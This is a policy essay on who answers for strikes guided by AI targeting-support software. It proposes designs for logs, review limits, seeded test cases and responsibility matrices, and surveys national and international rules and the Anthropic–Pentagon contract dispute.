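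The need for secrecy also explains less of the delay in publishing findings than armed forces sometimes imply. In 1988 the Pentagon released the findings on the Vincennes, with some passages blacked out, within seven weeks of the shootdown, while its ships were still operating in the Gulf. Nine months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon has still not published a report.

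## Designing the decision process so that someone answers for it

Suppose an investigator opens the file on the family home that AI decision-support software flagged as an enemy command post. The file contains a target number, the coordinates, a lawyer's initials and the time a colonel approved the strike. The investigator can learn from it who approved the strike, but not what the colonel knew, whether the analyst could have objected, or who decided that six minutes was enough time to look at the evidence.

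Several changes to the approval process would close these gaps, and some might prevent the strike. Hardly anyone has tested them on decisions to use force, so most of the evidence comes from other fields, such as airport security and medicine.

### When oversight is effective

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give four conditions that a person overseeing an AI system must meet:

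- **Causal power.** The person can change the outcome. A stop button that doesn't work gives them no such power.
- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough to recognise a risk and to know what would avert it.
- **Self-control.** The person can choose an action and carry it out, which exhaustion or a very dull job may prevent.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk, and no other duty pulls them the other way.

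Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility by the first three conditions. On their account, an analyst who lacks power or knowledge is a poor safeguard and is not responsible for failing. Giving the analyst both would improve the safeguard and make the analyst answerable. But an analyst who never bothered to open the file also lacks knowledge, so "access" has to include evidence the analyst could easily have looked at.

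The fourth condition is hard to meet in a headquarters. A commander who needs targets destroyed by evening has a motive to accept the software's nominations, and so is a poor choice as the only check on them.

Longo wants operators to be able to contest a system's output, and warns that they can keep formal responsibility while losing any practical means of dissent. To contest a nomination, an analyst needs either a reason to distrust the software in this case or independent evidence that it is wrong. The screen could display a warning that the software was trained on few houses of this type. It could also have a button that requests a new image and pauses the nomination until the image arrives. No one seems to have published a test of such a button in a targeting cell.

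### One owner and a written reason

Nobody has said publicly who approved the strike on the school in Minab. An army could prevent that uncertainty by making one person responsible for each strike and having them write the reason for it in their own words before the order goes out. Another person, probably more senior, would be responsible for the decision to use the software at all. Assigning responsibility this way addresses the problem of many hands, and writing the reason makes the person responsible for the strike think about the target at least briefly.

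The closest evidence from real uses of force concerns American police. Almost all departments require a report when an officer fires a gun, but in 2013 only about 46% required one whenever an officer drew a gun, according to the political science site Good Authority. Jennings and Rubado compared several policies and found that only requiring a report when an officer points a gun without firing was associated with significantly fewer gun deaths. They estimate that this rule could have prevented at least 40 deaths in ten departments between 2000 and 2015. In *Use of force policies associated with less police violence*, Wesley Jennings reports a "gradual, permanent reduction" in police shootings in Dallas after the same rule was introduced. Departments that adopt the rule may also be more careful in other ways, and none of this involved AI, but few of the other designs have this much support.

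The police rule requires paperwork when an officer uses force, but not when the officer leaves the gun holstered. An army could easily do the opposite by asking analysts to explain their decisions only when they overrule the software. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after an override may let a bad output stand if they think they could not justify changing it.

After a few hundred strikes, the written reasons may all read "valid military target, confirmed by intelligence". Even a well-written reason may have little to do with why the owner approved the strike. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper about delegating work to AI agents, says that reading such records is not enough and proposes testing them by changing something and comparing the results. The owner of a strike decision could name a fact that would have changed it, such as children's clothes drying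 on the roof. Trainers could later put that fact into a similar practice file and see whether the owner rejects the target.

Naming an owner also doesn't give that person new authority. In the AI teams that Srinivasan and colleagues tested, having the authority to change the work helped more than being told to take responsibility.

### Recording what the operator could see

In February 2024 an American airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing near a parked car. That month, Central Command's chief technology officer said Project Maven's software had helped identify the targets of the strikes. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally, and reporters then asked whether AI had caused the error. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a spokesperson first said there was no indication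 of AI in the targeting process, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike had used AI.

A log would have settled that question. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Project Maven, already puts a standard disclosure on intelligence products made with AI, so an army could begin by copying that disclosure into the strike file. A fuller log would also record the software version, the score it gave, the images and messages the analyst opened, and how long each stayed open.

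What the screen displayed matters most. The designer of the screen shares the fault for a mistaken strike if the analyst had to open a third menu to find the date of an image, even if officials can truthfully say that the date was in the system.

Chiodo and colleagues favour arrangements in which the person and the AI go back and forth, because this gives the person more chances to notice a mistake. A log of each exchange would make it easier to assign responsibility afterwards, though a long conversation could still leave it unclear whether the person or the AI first suggested the target.

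Records also have to be preserved. In 2015 a Dutch airstrike in Hawija, Iraq, killed at least 70 civilians. The next morning, the detachment commander ticked "no" for suspected civilian harm on a form because he had not seen hard evidence. The military later claimed that it had overwritten its video of the aftermath. In March 2025 the video turned up at a military base and showed an industrial area "completely wiped out", according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025). By then an independent committee, set up after parliament asked for an inquiry in 2020, had delivered its report to the Netherlands Ministry of Defence (2025). Automatically sending a copy of each log to independent investigators would make such losses less likely.

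Recording may not make anyone more careful. David Yokum and colleagues ran a randomised trial of body cameras with more than 2,000 police officers in Washington, D.C., and found no detectable effect on how often officers used force. Nobody seems to have run a similar trial with targeting logs.

### Showing the age of the data and asking for a judgement first

In March 2016 a Dutch aircraft bombed a building at the University of Mosul and killed seven civilians. American intelligence had identified the building as housing for Islamic State members and their families, who seem to have left before the strike. The intelligence was seven weeks old. Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm* reports that this was within the coalition's limit, which remains classified.

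A screen that turned red only once the data passed the age limit would have given no warning. It would be better to display the age of the data beside the type of place, since seven weeks may not matter for a dam but matters a great deal for a flat in a city under attack. The Dutch inquiry recommended that planners assess the time between the last update and the use of weapons. The display should also trace each claim to its source, so that five reports based on one phone intercept appear as one piece of evidence. To convey uncertainty, it could show how often the software has been wrong when it gave the same score in similar places.

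An interface can also hide the software's answer until the analyst has given one. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that making people decide first reduced their over-reliance on AI. But people liked and trusted this design less, and an irritated analyst might type anything just to see the software's answer.

Two experiments with military themes suggest that answering before seeing advice probably helps mainly when people can go back to the evidence. Participants in both Holbrook's drone simulation and Kahn's aircraft test answered before they received advice. Those in the drone simulation, who had to rely on memory, changed their answers to follow the advice far more often. Neither experiment compared this order with showing the advice first, and there seems to be no comparison of the two orders from real targeting.

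Hiding the software's answer is also hard, because an analyst who finds a building in a queue of suspected command posts already knows that the software flagged it as one. To hide this, the army would have to mix in buildings that the software had not flagged, which would add to the analyst's work.

### Real power to refuse

The Dutch officer known as the Red Card Holder could veto strikes by Dutch aircraft. For the Hawija strike, that officer had no Dutch intelligence, no Dutch means of verifying the American information, and no Dutch military lawyer present. According to documents that Airwars obtained, the officer knew that the damage might exceed the official estimate. At least one other ally had refused to carry out the strike based on the available intelligence. The Dutch have since committed to including legal and intelligence expertise in target approval for every strike.

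The other ally's refusal did not stop the attack. If a refusal isn't recorded in the target's file, headquarters can keep asking until somebody agrees. The file should therefore include every refusal, and the next person headquarters asks should have to answer them before approving the attack.

Refusing should also take no more effort than approving. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra work. A targeting screen can have the same effect if "reject" opens a form and "approve" does not. If refusing changes nothing, it may not feel like a choice, and Faas and colleagues found that people have a weaker sense of having caused a result when they don't feel they had a choice.

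Analysts may not believe a promise to protect those who reject targets if their promotion depends on how many they approve. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI that writes and tests software, suggests comparing how often people override a machine with how often it is wrong. If 5% of a system's target nominations are wrong and a unit rejects only one in a thousand, its analysts are either not checking them or are afraid to object. A quota for rejections would be a mistake, because analysts could meet it by rejecting valid targets.

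### Limits on targets per reviewer

Medicine has a precedent for limiting a reviewer's load. After reports in the 1980s that overworked American laboratories had missed signs of cervical cancer, federal rules limited each person to screening at most 100 slides in 24 hours. The rules also forbid laboratories to treat this limit as a performance target.

A targeting cell could set a similar cap, along with a minimum time for each target. Airwars reports that the former director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If each decision were reviewed for ten minutes, about 167 reviewers would have to work at once, though many of the decisions dismiss a target, so people would not need to review them all. Sterz and colleagues suggest using a tool to select the outputs that need a person's attention. That would save time, but nobody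 would review the errors that the tool missed.

It is unclear where to set the limit. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, notes that findings conflict on whether time pressure increases automation bias, and that the effect may depend on the task. An army would have to test its own reviewers at different speeds, and none seems to have published such a test.

Frequent waivers would turn the limit into a formality. Where a decision has to happen faster than a competent reviewer can work, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes that the step no longer be called human review and that the machine act within bounds people set beforehand. For a targeting system, this would mean admitting that the system works much like an autonomous weapon. Responsibility would then fall mainly on the people who set those bounds.

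### Responsibility matrices

Longo warns that blame tends to land on the operator nearest the system unless an organisation makes specific roles accountable. One way to do this is a responsibility matrix, which lists the tasks over a system's whole life and gives each one to a particular role. For the software that flagged the family home, it might look like this:

| Stage | Task | Who answers for it |
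|---|---|---|
| Design | Show the date of each image on the main screen | Supplier's product manager |
| Purchase | Test the error rate on houses like those in the war zone | Head of the buying office |
| Deployment | Set the review time and the number of reviewers | Operations chief |
| Data | Replace old images and correct the target database | Head of the intelligence section |
| Use | Decide whether to strike this building | Strike owner |
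| Update | Repeat the tests after each change to the model | Head of the testing office |
| After the strike | Look for civilian deaths | Chief of assessment |

The tasks should be specific enough that it is clear when someone has failed at them. A task to look for civilian deaths, for example, should require more than watching aerial video. In an internal American review that Just Security quotes, assessments based on such video had missed civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases where investigators on the ground later found them.

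No study seems to have tested these matrices for the use of force, but research on surgical checklists suggests that the matrices could become mere paperwork. In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals introduced a safety checklist. In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths after hospitals across Ontario adopted checklists. A common explanation is that some teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. A matrix could likewise become a formality if the head of intelligence is answerable for old images but has no budget for new ones.

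### Seeded false cases

Many countries require airports to test their security screeners by inserting pictures of guns and explosives into X-ray images of real bags. A screener who spots one learns immediately that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must retrain, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. The low-prevalence effect is people's tendency to miss things they rarely see. The paper's experiments suggest that test items can reduce this effect, and also examine whether they do so for targets that look different from the test items. The same tendency could affect people who review the nominations of targeting software, because wrong nominations become rarer as the software improves.

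An army could put false target nominations into the review queue, such as a clinic labelled as a barracks, and block them from reaching a weapon. This would measure how many wrong recommendations its reviewers catch, a figure that is currently missing. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, also propose judging oversight by whether people detect and override wrong outputs.

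Measuring how reliably a reviewer catches false targets takes many cases. If a reviewer catches eight out of ten, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. With 48 out of 60, the range narrows to about 68% to 89%. A reviewer who sees 40 targets a day, of which one in 20 is false, would need 30 working days to reach 60 cases. Commanders would get reliable figures sooner for a whole team than for one person.

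The false cases also have to be realistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that inserted images sometimes look artificial, which could make the tests less useful. In targeting, cases like Minab, where a file looks consistent but is out of date, are harder to design. Some tests should therefore use a plausible military file for a building that a recent image would show is a school.

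*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies run a similar test, planting flaws and counting those that both AI monitors and human reviewers miss. An army could send false cases through the whole approval process, from analyst to commander, because testing one reviewer would not show whether the others catch what that reviewer misses.

### The file after the strike

Suppose the army had adopted all these designs before it bombed the family home. The investigator might now find the following:

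| Design | Entry in the file |
|---|---|
| Owner and reason | The colonel wrote: "Two phones linked to brigade staff are here every night. I would cancel if we saw children." |
| Record of the screen | The score of 87 was in large type. The analyst never opened the menu that gave the image's date, which was 47 days before the strike. |
| Judgement first | The analyst first answered "house, possibly empty", and changed this to "command post" 40 seconds after seeing the score. |
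| Power to refuse | The day before, another officer had refused the target and asked for a new image. No drone was available. |
| Review limit | This was the analyst's 41st target of the shift. The limit was 30, but the operations chief had waived it. |
| Responsibility matrix | The head of intelligence was responsible for new images and had twice reported a shortage of drones. |
| Seeded cases | The team had caught 22 of 60 false cases the previous month. The operations chief had received the result. |

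The colonel still has to explain why the phones outweighed the earlier refusal. But the operations chief, whom the original file did not mention, now has more to explain, because that officer waived the limit knowing that the team missed nearly two-thirds of the false cases. The supplier should explain why the image's date was in a menu.

If the entries showed instead that the image was two days old, the analyst had spent half an hour on it, the team had caught 55 of the 60 false cases and nobody had objected, the investigator might find no one at fault.

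### What the designs cost

The most obvious drawback is delay. If it takes 20 minutes to write a reason and get a new image, an army loses little when the target is a fixed headquarters. But a crew trying to destroy a rocket launcher before it fires on a town may be too late. The army could allow a shorter process for emergencies, as long as it recorded how often commanders used it. Without binding rules, a commander in a hurry could treat almost every strike as an emergency.

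People who expect an investigator to read their notes may also write to protect themselves. An analyst might leave out a doubt because it would look damning later, even though the colonel needs to know about it. Sterz and colleagues expect that feeling accountable could make people more attentive or more stressed. An army could promise not to punish anyone just for recording a doubt, but it would still have to let investigators ask why somebody ignored one.

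The named owner may also take the blame for other people's faults. Devitt uses the term "cooked apples" for good soldiers whom an army puts in positions where they cannot make decisions properly. He proposes assessing such work for psychological risks, as employers assess other hazards. A strike owner who signs for facts they cannot check is in this position. The form could let owners list what they took on trust and from whom, so that they answer for their own judgement and the intelligence section answers for its database. If the colonel had no power to delay the strike or order a new image, the army should have named an owner who did.

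## What states, international bodies and suppliers require

Governments wrote most of their rules on military AI for weapons that attack without anyone's approval. Many of those rules don't apply when an officer approves a target that software recommended, even if the officer looked at the screen for only 20 seconds.

Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, compare the two kinds of system for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Autonomous weapons operate only in the phase when forces carry out an attack, while AI-DSS can affect several phases of targeting. Lawyers ask whether the user of an autonomous weapon could foresee and control its effects, but with an AI-DSS they worry that the user relies on it too heavily and passively approves its output.

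Blanchard and Bruun give governments three options: add decision support to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start separate talks, or make no special rules for it. They think their comparison could justify any of the three and that the choice depends on what states are willing to do.

| Rule or forum | Binding? | Covers AI-DSS? | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | On the Pentagon | No, only weapons | The officials who approve a weapon |
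| Article 36 weapons reviews | On states that joined the treaty | Disputed | The state |
| Political Declaration on military AI | No | Yes | Each state decides |
| REAIM summits | No | Yes | Each state decides |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | No rules yet | Not directly | Nobody yet |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Some police systems, no military ones | Makers and police forces |
| British defence AI policy | On the Ministry of Defence | Yes | Designated senior officers |

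### The American directive

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. It dates from 2012, and the version that took effect in January 2023 was still current in spring 2026. Under the directive, the people who command and operate a weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The US government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term, and the policy does not require a person to approve each shot.

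The directive is more specific about who must approve an autonomous weapon. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree before formal development begins, and a similar group must agree before the weapon enters service. The deputy secretary can waive this review for an urgent military need, but Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver. The Pentagon must also tell Congress within 30 days if it changes the directive.

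None of this applies to targeting software such as Maven, because it is not a weapon. Missiles fired at the targets it nominates usually do not need senior review either, because the directive generally exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. An officer who clicks on the first item in a list ranked by software counts as having selected a target. Software can therefore nominate thousands of targets without the senior approval that a drone may need even if it never kills anyone.

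### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether international law would prohibit a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. The United States, which is not a party to the protocol, reviews new weapons under its own policy.

Lawyers disagree about whether states must review the legality of targeting software. Klaudia Klonowska, a specialist in the law of war, has argued that states should review decision-support systems that can influence targeting. That seems right for software that helps determine who is attacked. But it is hard to set a limit, because maps and radios also help officers choose targets, and nobody reviews those.

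A state might learn little from a legal review of its AI decision support system. The review tests whether the law prohibits the software, and almost any recommendation software would pass because a careful officer could use it lawfully. Reviewers would learn more by testing the software with the analysts who will use it, at the speed headquarters expects.

States don't have to publish their reviews, and few are known to have a formal procedure. According to Malik and colleagues, no government has yet published a review of a cyber weapon that uses AI. The duty to review falls on the state as a whole, so a failed review does not by itself show which official should answer for it.

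### Declarations and summits

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states endorsed it. It covers decision support as well as weapons. These states agree that senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses and that training should reduce the risk of automation bias. But each state interprets these measures for itself, and no outside body checks whether it has taken them.

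The declaration may also have lost influence in the country that wrote it. Hegseth issued an AI strategy in January 2026, and its section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" redefined responsible AI at the Pentagon.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have a similarly broad scope. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 states endorsed a "blueprint for action". At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration. The United States and China did not sign.

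### The UN talks in November 2026

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one state can block a decision.

At the treaty's review conference in Geneva, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), delegates weakened the text during the final night. They replaced "negotiate", which Russia would not accept, with "elaborate", changed "protocol" to "instrument", and removed a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold strongly opposes the outcome, but CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weaker agreement to opposition from arms producers including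 the United States and Russia.

An expert group will keep drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the result should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. This weakens the case for Blanchard and Bruun's first option, adding decision support to these talks. States that can't agree to negotiate about weapons that attack on their own are unlikely to agree on how long an analyst should review the software's output. A separate process without the consensus rule would move faster, though the states with the most advanced targeting software might not join.

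### The EU AI Act and the police

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it excludes defence entirely, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. The exclusion depends on how an organisation uses a system, so the Act can apply to software built for an army if police start using it.

For police, the Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The maker must design such a system so that a person can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. The police force must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and normally keep the system's logs for at least six months. If a force assigns oversight to an untrained dispatcher, an inquiry can identify the duty the force broke.

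The strictest rule covers software that identifies people remotely, such as live facial recognition. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. However, national or EU law can exempt the police where lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate, and police are among the users most likely to use force after a match.

The EU AI Act might not cover a gun detector like the one at Kenwood High School. Its high-risk list for policing mostly covers systems that assess people, for example by predicting whether someone will commit a crime, and software that looks for gun-shaped objects does not clearly fit. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone many of them until December 2027. Each member state decides whether regulators can fine its public authorities, so a police force that breaks the rules may not face a fine.

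### Britain's targeting plans

In 2025 the British government promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027. It would connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the armed forces, so that a satellite might find a target and software help an officer choose between a jet, a drone and a cyberattack. Britain's defence AI policy, published in 2024, covers such systems and requires the main parts of the Ministry of Defence to appoint senior officers responsible for AI.

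In *Autonomous military targeting*, an article for the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) raises concerns about human control under Britain's plans and criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. For years the ministry has acknowledged only one civilian death from its air campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, a figure that outside monitors find implausible.

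These two criticisms are connected because a senior officer can answer for a targeting system only if somebody counts its mistakes. If the ministry records one civilian death before it introduces the new software and one after, Parliament can't tell whether the software made strikes safer or nobody looked for other deaths.

### Telling legislatures

Malik and colleagues propose that governments notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising certain autonomous cyber operations. The committee would already handle secret material, as the intelligence committees of the US Congress do. The government would confirm who was responsible for the operation and that somebody had assessed its proportionality, and would describe the targets and foreseeable side effects. The committee could then publish a redacted summary.

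A ministry could satisfy this rule with a vague letter, so the committee would also question the technical staff in private. Malik and colleagues reason that a misleading letter is easy to write, but several people would find it hard to give the same false account under repeated questioning. They know of no direct test of this idea.

Malik and colleagues examined oversight bodies in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia, and found that at most one of the six could lawfully receive such a notice today. The laws that give these bodies access to secrets often bar them from information about particular ongoing operations. A legislature could change its own law without waiting for a treaty, but a government that values secrecy would probably resist.

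The proposal does not cover decision support because it applies only when no person approves the individual operation. Extending it to every AI-assisted strike would be impractical, since a committee can't examine 1,000 notices a day. A better trigger would be the decision to start using a targeting system in a new campaign. The notice could give the tested error rate, the minimum review time and the name of the official who accepted them. Legislators would then know whom to question if the error rate turned out to be wrong.

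### Commitments that other states can check

A promise to keep humans in control is hard to verify, because the same drone can attack with or without human approval. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The attacking state would record what the operator saw and did, and keep the recording secret. It would give an international body a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that would be different if the file were changed even slightly. If investigators later asked about a strike, the state could show them the recording, and they could use the hash to check that nobody had altered it.

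The method suits decision support fairly well, because the recording could show how long an analyst spent on a target and whether the screen displayed a warning. It would also have made the file on a strike like the one at Minab much harder to edit after the deaths became public. But investigators could not learn what is in a file from its hash, and a state could still refuse to open the file or fail to record some strikes. Investigators would also need to know how many strikes took place. States that would not accept the word "negotiate" in November are unlikely to accept such inspections soon.

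### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Because there are so few binding rules, some limits on military AI now come from suppliers' contracts. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, the language model made by the AI company Anthropic, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The agreement's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

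Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits or directly see how the Pentagon used the model, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). As the court describes them, the two limits do not prohibit Claude from helping to nominate targets for a human to approve. The dispute was therefore about the use of AI that most existing rules already address, and the limits would not have restricted most decision support.

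In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". In February he gave Anthropic three days to accept this or be designated a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defence work. As an alternative, he threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon applied the label under two laws.

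Courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In August the California court found the first unlawful, partly because it was retaliation for the company's public criticism. The judge noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one. That ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar the model from defence work, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

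On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon might not return to Claude. By September, it had moved 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers, and officials expected to move the rest by October, as Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

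### Should companies set the limits?

The best argument for letting suppliers set limits is that they know how their models fail. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that the company's proposed limits came from its understanding of Claude's failure modes, and that he was not second-guessing military expertise. Similarly, a drug company states which uses it has tested, and a doctor who prescribes the drug for something else takes on more of the responsibility.

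A written limit can also help establish responsibility after a disaster, even if the supplier can't enforce it. Officials who used a model for a purpose its maker had called unsafe could hardly claim the failure was unforeseeable. If the contract allowed "any lawful use", they might say the maker had raised no objection.

The main argument against letting suppliers restrict military uses of their products is that voters can remove a government but not a company's board. Hegseth objected to any supplier holding a "veto power" over the Pentagon, and Amodei accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. Refusing to sell a product for one purpose is still different from deciding whether to attack someone, but the difference shrinks if a military depends on a single supplier and can't replace it quickly.

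The Pentagon also feared Claude might stop working when it was needed. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, though the company suggested this was a misunderstanding. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch". The appeals court replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

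That fear is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier that trains and updates its own models. A company that publishes its limits at least tells officers in advance what it objects to. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the label. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its request for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

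Company limits are therefore a weak check on decision support. The customer can switch to a supplier without them, and a company under financial pressure can drop its own. Congress could write similar limits into law for all suppliers, which would answer the democratic objection and stop the Pentagon from switching suppliers to avoid them.

### Rules that give somebody a task

In 2019 the states in the UN talks endorsed the principle that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability can't pass to machines. The states that signed the Seoul blueprint agreed to much the same principle. It stops an army from blaming the software, but it doesn't help decide which humans are responsible. In the bombing of the family home, that could be the analyst, the lawyer, the commander or the engineers.

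A rule would be more useful to an inquiry if it assigned a task to a particular person or office. The EU AI Act does this for some police systems. Britain's policy does it within the defence ministry, but the ministry enforces the policy itself, so a victim's family has no way to complain under it. Directive 3000.09 identifies the responsible officials most precisely, but it covers autonomy in weapon systems rather than decision support.

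The Pentagon could fix that fairly easily by requiring the same officials to approve targeting software before a campaign. They would have to sign off on its tested error rate, the age of the data it may use and the time each reviewer gets. Suppliers update the software often, so the officials would also need a rule on which changes require a new signature. Having signed, they could not say that nobody had asked them to decide how many mistakes were acceptable, though signing would not make them culpable for every mistaken strike.
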